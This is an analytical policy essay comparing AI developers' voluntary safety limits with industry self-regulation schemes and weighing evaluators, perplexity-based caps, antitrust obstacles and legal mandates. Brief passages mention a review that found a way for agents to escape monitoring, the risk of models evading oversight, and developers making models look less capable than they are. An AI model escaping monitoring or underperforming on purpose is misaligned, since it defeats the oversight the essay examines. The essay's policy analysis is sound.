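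The regulator's own weakness also makes it harder to judge what self-policing achieved. The watchdog group POGO complained in 1996 that the NRC had yet to verify 389 high-priority safety improvements that operators claimed to have made. Either the industry was doing a lot without a regulator checking, or part of the improvement existed only on paper. In 2002, workers at Ohio's Davis-Besse plant discovered that acid had eaten a hole almost through the reactor's steel lid, which both INPO's peer inspectors and the NRC had failed to catch.

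INPO probably helped a good deal, because it had expert inspectors, frequent visits and consequences for the people in charge, all of which Responsible Care lacked. But nobody has separated its effect from the regulator's. The operators could also afford to cooperate, since most had local monopolies and didn't lose customers to cheaper competitors when they spent more on safety.

### When does a promise change conduct?

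In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) tested the regulator's role directly. They studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had committed to look for, report and correct their own violations, and the study examined which of these followed through.

Facilities were more likely to keep their commitments to police themselves if regulators closely watched them and their competitors, or if they had made the commitments without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with a poor record of obeying the law were much less likely to do so.

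The finding about threats seems to conflict with Coglianese and Nash's view that voluntary programmes depend on threats, but regularly inspecting every company is different from telling one company to sign or face a penalty. A manager who signs to avoid a penalty may want only to remove the threat, which signing does. A manager who signs because she thinks the rule is sensible still wants it to work afterwards, and regular inspections assure her that competitors can't get ahead by cheating.

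On this evidence, Anthropic's waiting period meets one of the conditions, since the company adopted it without any threat of punishment. It doesn't meet the other, because no regulator checks whether Anthropic or its rivals are using new models to build the next ones. The facilities were also promising to police their compliance with air pollution rules that already bound them by law, whereas AI developers are mostly promising to do things that no law requires.

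### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

Banks formed the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in April 2021 with United Nations support. Its 43 founding members promised to cut the emissions from the activities they financed to net zero by 2050, and to publish interim targets for 2030. Membership grew to more than 140 banks. No regulator enforced the promise, and a bank could leave at any time.

The alliance seems to have changed little while it lasted. *Business as Usual*, by Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, compared banks that had made net-zero commitments with banks that hadn't. The committed banks didn't cut lending to the industries they had targeted for reduction any more than the others did, and the study found no evidence that they had persuaded their borrowers to become cleaner.

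Republican politicians in the United States accused climate alliances of breaking competition law by acting together against fossil fuel companies. Goldman Sachs left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in December 2024, a month after Donald Trump's election victory, and the rest of the six largest American banks followed within about a month. Large Canadian and Japanese banks left in the next few months. The remaining members loosened the alliance's climate target in April 2025, but HSBC, Barclays and UBS still left that summer. The alliance suspended its activities in August and closed on 3 October 2025, though its guidance remained available to banks.

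Many departing banks said they would keep their own climate targets. Some may have been sincere, but a bank that leaves no longer has to report against a common standard. The speed of the collapse fits the two-developer game, in which restraint is worthwhile only when others are likely to show it too. Each departure left the remaining members more exposed to competitors and to politicians who might sue them.

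The threat of legal action is also a problem for AI developers. In most of these cases the government wanted the industry to do more, or at least didn't object, but the banks faced politicians who wanted them to do less. King and Lenox note that competition law often restricts how far companies can punish one another for breaking a collective agreement. A deal between AI developers to delay their models could draw the same accusation as the banks' alliance, especially from an administration that wants faster progress.

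### The cases side by side

The table scores the industry cases alongside the scientific ones, from 0 to 2 on the same five features. Higher scores again favour the limit.

| Case | Few actors | Small gain forgone | Visible breach | Outside enforcement | Clear end | Total | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 | Collapsed within weeks |
| Fission, 1940 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 7 | Held into the war |
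| Recombinant DNA | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 | Held until rules replaced it |
| Bird flu | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 | Held for a year |
| Embryo editing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | One researcher broke it |
| Mirror bacteria | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 | Holding, but untested |
| Responsible Care before 2005 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Fewer accidents, no faster cuts in pollution |
| 33/50 programme | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 | Emissions fell, but the cause is disputed |
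| Nuclear operators' institute | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 7 | Plants improved, but the cause is disputed |
| Net-Zero Banking Alliance | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Closed after four and a half years |
| AI developers' limits, 2026 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | Some kept, some loosened |

AI developers score 2 for their small number and 0 for the gain forgone, because a serious limit reduces their revenue and may put them behind competitors. They score 1 for visibility, since anyone can see a release but hardly anyone can see how a company uses its models internally. Enforcement scores 0 because outside evaluators have no power to punish a breach. Only some limits have a clear end. The 14-day waiting period, scored on its own, gets 5 because developers give up less under it than under most limits and its length is fixed.

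Responsible Care has one of the lowest totals in the scoring, yet it has lasted for more than 35 years. It probably survived because it let companies set their own targets, so they had little reason to leave. This exposes a flaw in the scoring, since a high total may help a demanding limit last but is not necessary for an undemanding one. The longevity of a developer's safety framework is therefore poor evidence that the framework restrains anyone.

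AI developers would presumably like to follow the example of the institute founded after Three Mile Island. Like nuclear plant operators, they are few in number, and a disaster at one could lead to regulation of them all. But they compete for the same customers, and they have no equivalent of the NRC or of an insurer that would refuse to cover them.

Responsible Care is a closer comparison. Its members competed with each other, wrote rules about management rather than results, judged their own progress and hoped to avoid government regulation. Outside audits came later but made no measurable difference, which suggests that such audits may not make the White House Accord more effective.

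The comparison between AI and chemicals fails in two ways. A few frontier AI developers can watch each other much more easily than 1,500 chemical firms could, but the effects of their self-regulation are harder to measure. Chemical plants had been reporting their toxic emissions by law since 1987, two years before Responsible Care began, so King and Lenox could tell that members were doing no better than other firms. Nobody collects comparable figures on how many of a ministry's decisions its staff still make themselves, or could still make if they had to.

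## What would make developers' limits hold?

Nuclear operators followed their institute's standards partly because a regulator and insurers backed the institute. AI developers' limits have no such backing. Proposals to create it range from promises that leave everything to the companies to laws that would let officials stop a training run.

### Promises that depend on rivals

A developer that makes its limit conditional on its rivals' limits doesn't have to fear holding back alone. So far, though, developers have mostly used conditions to excuse themselves from their limits. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another company releases something dangerous, and Anthropic has no duty to delay when a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for a verifiable pause among several laboratories was more ambitious. According to Scientific American, the company loosely modeled it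 on treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles but offered few specifics.

One way to do this is a promise that takes effect only when rivals have signed it too. Suppose A signs in the game between developers A and B where racing alone gets a developer 4. If B refuses, the limit never takes effect, both race, and each gets 1, which is what A would have got anyway. If B signs, each gets 3. So A loses nothing by signing, as long as each developer would notice the other cheating soon enough to deter it.

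The companies would also have to decide what follows a breach. If one breach permanently ends the agreement, a false alarm can end it too. Joliot refused to join the 1939 fission pact partly because he wrongly thought his American rivals were publishing. A milder rule would let each company reduce its restraint only by as much as its rival did. If company B waits ten days instead of fourteen before using a new model for research, company A may wait ten days next time. A false alarm about B would then shorten A's wait by only four days.

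But a company looking for an excuse can nearly always find a rival that is doing less. If the promise covers only American companies, a ministry can get a Chinese open-weight model a few months later, and if it covers every company with a capable model, any one of them can release the rest by refusing. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if all the relevant parties joined. A clear answer would show how much of Amodei's opposition to stopping comes from fear of rivals and how much from wanting the technology regardless of them.

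### Evaluators inside the company

Companies can't rely on conditional promises unless they know what their rivals are doing. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to pace development, and compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Embedded evaluators can also see information that outside researchers can't. Wang and colleagues, for example, could score companies only on what the companies had published.

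Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had started giving METR this access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the hidden text.

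METR's terms are the most generous of three levels. At the lowest level, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Under those terms, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

OpenAI pledged in September to match Anthropic's commitment, but less is public about the access it gives reviewers. NDTV reports that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, and that Anthropic became more open as its talks went on. METR and Redwood Research's pilot review at OpenAI found a way for agents to escape monitoring, which shows that outsiders can discover serious faults when a company gives them access.

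Evaluators also need to be independent. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), they shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. However, Anthropic and OpenAI still choose who evaluates them. METR takes no payment for this work, but an evaluator that fears losing its access may still soften its reports.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs doubts that six people can audit a frontier laboratory. He points out in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks have teams of resident examiners. Anthropic's own figures support him. One of its monitoring systems flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, so six people each spending 40 hours a week on them would have less than nine seconds per transcript. But they could do a narrower job well, such as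 checking a waiting period, which mainly requires knowing when training ended and when researchers first used the model.

Even with a much larger team, METR couldn't stop a company from breaking its own rule. If METR reports a violation, the report has an effect only if investors, recruits or legislators act on it. Compulsory audits had no measurable effect on the chemical industry's emissions or accidents. METR has better access to the risk itself than an auditor who checks whether a company has a plan, but it has no more power over the company.

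### A shared measure of capability

Evaluators can compare developers only if a limit means the same thing at each one. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on perplexity. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he argues that progress on this one measure has largely determined what OpenAI's models can do.

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. If the tokens that actually came next had probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

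log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*,

and perplexity is *e* raised to that power. Lower scores mean better predictions.

Suppose a model gives the four tokens in a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. These multiply to 0.01, whose natural logarithm is −4.61. Dividing by four and changing the sign gives a log-perplexity of 1.15, or a perplexity of about 3.2. The perplexity would be about the same if the model had given each token a probability of one third. A better model might give the same tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2, lowering the log-perplexity to 0.80 and the perplexity to 2.2.

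OpenAI puts GPT-3.5 at a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91, and its recent models are below 0.8. A model at about 0.76 began to answer long-standing questions in mathematics, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. This is a good reason to use a general measure, because a test for one dangerous ability can't detect another that nobody thought of. Developers can also measure log-perplexity during pre-training, before anyone uses the model.

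Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would not pass an agreed score until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. One possible milestone for passing it is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that he hasn't specified the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that he hasn't set a first limit or a date either. In the same article, Microsoft's AI chief objects that different laboratories' scores aren't directly comparable.

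Different developers' log-perplexity figures aren't comparable, partly because developers divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two companies' models each give a text an overall probability of 0.01, but the first splits it into four tokens and the second into eight. The first model's log-perplexity is 1.15 and the second's is 0.58, although they predicted the text equally well. Under a rule against going below 0.8, only the second company would be in breach. Dividing the negative log probability by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve this.

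It's harder to agree on the text to test models on. OpenAI uses a fixed sample of its own code that it kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. A rival's model might do worse on this sample simply because the rival writes code in a different style. An evaluator could keep a secret collection of new text and test every model on it, but under a cap, developers would still have a reason to make their models look less capable than they are. For example, a developer could leave out of its training data the kind of text it expected in the test.

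Perplexity also misses improvements that come from letting a model reason at length before it answers, because it measures how well the model guesses the next token straight away. Working step by step may let a model solve a problem whose answer it couldn't have guessed, but its perplexity stays the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart and most of its progress in between came from reasoning and other later training. A limit slightly below GPT-4's score might have allowed nearly all of that progress. Pachocki, quoted in Mint's *Explained*, acknowledges these problems and wants to use perplexity together with other measurements.

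### Why rivals may not be free to agree

American competition law may forbid developers from agreeing on a common limit. The Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If carmakers agreed to hold back their new models for six months, for example, buyers would have to make do with the old ones, and a court would probably find the agreement illegal.

An agreement between developers to limit autonomy may violate antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court held that companies can't defend a restraint on competition by claiming that competition itself is dangerous.

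AI developers already face a similar claim. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that on 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) in a federal court in California. They hope to represent subscribers nationwide. They allege that the companies coordinated a slowdown largely on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and leaders of the other three publicly agreed with it. They argue that a slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable.

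The plaintiffs object to competitors deciding together to slow down, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They don't object if a company slows down alone, or if companies ask the government for rules.

The companies' later conduct seems weak evidence of a secret deal, because OpenAI and Anthropic paused different work at different times and Google kept releasing models. Adding signatures, dates and inspectors to a conditional promise would help developers rely on each other, but it would also leave no doubt that an agreement existed, making the case against them easier to prove.

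CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". A Justice Department promise not to sue wouldn't be enough, because private plaintiffs could still claim three times their losses. Congress could pass an exemption to protect the companies. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that Altman thinks developers can start without one. He may be right about sharing test methods, but agreeing to delay products is much riskier.

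The White House Accord helps a little. Its signatories agreed to develop standards together, and Altman has presented the perplexity proposal as a contribution to that work. Courts usually tolerate technical standards more readily than agreements to supply less. But the accord has no legal force, and a president's approval doesn't exempt companies from antitrust law. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled against oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to support prices, and held that officials' tacit approval would not have given them immunity.

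### Laws that enforce a developer's own framework

Developers don't need to agree with each other on restraint if a law requires it. The lightest laws let each developer largely decide what its safety framework says, then require it to follow that framework. Unlike a purely voluntary framework, such a law gives someone other than the developer the power to punish a breach.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, follows California's law closely and takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act goes further, because it requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks whatever their own frameworks require. They can follow a voluntary code of practice as one way to show that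 they comply.

| Law | What officials can enforce | Does it cover internal use? | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Publishing a framework and following it; incident reports | Yes | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours | Yes, on the Californian model | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| AI Act (EU) | Assessing and reducing serious risks; incident reports | Mostly not, if the model stays inside the company | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

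California's rules on internal use matter because a company may run a model for months before releasing it. Large developers must explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of these risks. But the law doesn't limit how much of its research a company may hand to AI.

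The fines in the two states are small. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is about ten minutes' sales, while the European maximum would be $1.5 billion. The European Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026. It can also restrict a model's sale or order the company to withdraw it.

In California, a developer can still rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes any major change, with its reasons, within 30 days after making the change. It can also write a separate document for the law. Mowshowitz says Anthropic did this with its Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. He concludes that a company will, if necessary, write one version for the law and another "for real". California can then hold Anthropic to the compliance framework, but not to everything in its better-known policy.

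California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves a bigger gap. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A ministry that gradually loses the ability to do its own casework will probably never cause such an incident, so a developer could follow its framework fully and still sell the ministry everything it asks for.

Amodei says Anthropic and other safety advocates concentrated on transparency at first because the dangers weren't yet visible, few policymakers wanted strict rules, and nobody knew exactly what such rules should require. He now thinks transparency isn't enough.

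### Limits written into law

In June 2026, Amodei called for mandatory tests for dangers including loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In November he also called for developers to be required to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve later ones. Freedom Bunker reports that a qualified agency could extend the wait. He compares the rule to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

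If research stopped during each wait, Anthropic's 14-day trial would hold the company to about 26 generations of models a year at most. The longer periods would have a much greater effect:

| Days to build a generation | Generations a year, no wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 4.1 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 30 | 12.2 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 7 | 52 | 5.4 | 3.8 |

As with the 14-day trial, though, older models could finish the next generation before the wait ended, so the real numbers could be higher than those in the table. A legislature could prevent this by also setting a minimum time between generations.

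Amodei wants risk assessments to cover internal training and use as well as products. Public agencies or licensed outsiders would run compulsory tests, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). A model's training or use could then be blocked if its abilities had passed certain limits and its safeguards hadn't improved to match. That would fix the main fault of the White House Accord, which doesn't oblige a company to stop, no matter what its auditors find.

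AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* favours a more direct rule in the long run. Independent assessors would estimate how much risk each company creates, and the government would set a maximum, such as a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per month. This would let a safer company move faster, but the group admits that the rule would need more preparation and might be hard to implement well. The choice of maximum matters a lot, because a risk of 1% a month adds up to more than 11% a year.

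None of these rules would directly keep a gradual loss of control reversible. According to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026), Ted Lieu, a Democratic member of Congress, asked Amodei whether Anthropic would certify that it can turn off its models and agents, now and in the future. That question comes closer to addressing reversibility. A regulator could similarly ask a ministry whether its staff could still do the casework if Anthropic turned its models and agents off.

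### What compulsory limits could get wrong

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, calls Amodei's plan a smart version of a very dangerous idea. Freedom Bunker reports that he expects the leading companies to write the rules, because they can afford large numbers of lawyers, and then to shut out competitors.

This is a serious danger for licences and compulsory tests, which a small company could struggle to afford. It's less serious for a waiting period. One that covered only models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's own rule does, would slow the leaders and help smaller companies catch up. Anthropic would be giving up an advantage, unless it could persuade officials to define the frontier in its favour.

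Le Pogam also objects that Amodei worries about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would control it. A regulator could block a safe model because a powerful company had lobbied against it, or approve a dangerous one because the government wanted it for the armed forces. The law could reduce this danger by leaving less to officials' judgement. A decision that safeguards don't match a model's abilities is much easier to bend than a count of 60 days. Courts could review decisions to block a model, and the power itself could expire unless the legislature renewed it.

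Officials also need enough knowledge to use such a power. The Institute for Progress wants Congress to give CAISI, the US government's testing centre, at least $84 million a year. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the duties listed in a federal framework proposed by OpenAI have to be carried out in sequence and have prerequisites the framework doesn't state. A power to block training has prerequisites too, because an agency can't fairly stop a model for failing a test until somebody has developed a reliable one.

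Countries that don't join might gain ground. InfoCom reports that President Trump has cited the danger of China catching up to argue for lighter rules. Suppose Chinese developers are six to twelve months behind, build at the same speed as American ones and never wait. If a generation takes three months to build, an American wait of 60 days per generation would use up the lead in about 15 to 30 months, and a 90-day wait in about 12 to 24. If a generation takes a week, either wait would use up the lead in roughly 6 to 13 months. These figures assume that American research stops during the wait and that Chinese developers gain nothing from copying American models, so the real lead would probably last longer.

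Amodei's answer is to slow China down too, by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, cutting off remote access to data centres and cracking down on distillation, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). If these controls work, they could preserve more of the lead. They wouldn't remove existing open-weight models, which a ministry could keep using throughout any waiting period.

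### Restraint between states

Export controls may also make China less willing to cooperate. Tom's Hardware reports that *China Daily* described Amodei's September proposal as a club whose founders wrote the "membership rules" before announcing the guest list. If the United States proposes slowing down together while it widens its own lead, Beijing could see the plan as a way of winning the race.

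Patell and Guest (2026) ask in *Demonstrating Restraint* how the United States could convince its adversaries that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They mainly want to prevent a frightened rival from starting a war before America gets too far ahead. But they note that the same fear could push foreign governments into increasingly reckless AI development, so reassurance might also make joint limits easier.

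A state can make a promise more believable by ensuring that breaking it would harm the state itself, for example through public embarrassment. Patell and Guest call this "tying hands". But AI could increase the gain from breaking the promise. Suppose breaking it would do 10 units of damage to America's reputation and bring 5 units of benefit. Rivals can then expect America to keep its word. If powerful AI raised the benefit to 1,000, the same damage would no longer deter America. A new government may also not share the aims of the one that made the promise.

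A state could instead take actions that make it very hard or impossible to break the promise later. Patell and Guest call these foreclosure guarantees. They also consider writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into AI systems' specifications and using hardware that prevents the systems from having certain abilities. Some of their other options depend on technology that doesn't exist yet.

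Patell and Guest think full reassurance would be very difficult if everyone knew America was about to gain overwhelming power. But in practice, rivals don't know whether such power is possible, whether America will get it or how it would use it. America might need only to reassure them a little, and only while its lead lasted.

Developers face the same two problems. First, Anthropic made its promise to pause in 2023, when it had little to lose by keeping it. Second, the managers who inherit a promise may have different aims from those who made it. Larger fines can help with the first problem only if they grow with what the company stands to gain from breaking its promise. A law can help with both because the company would no longer decide whether to drop the limit, though a later legislature could repeal the law.
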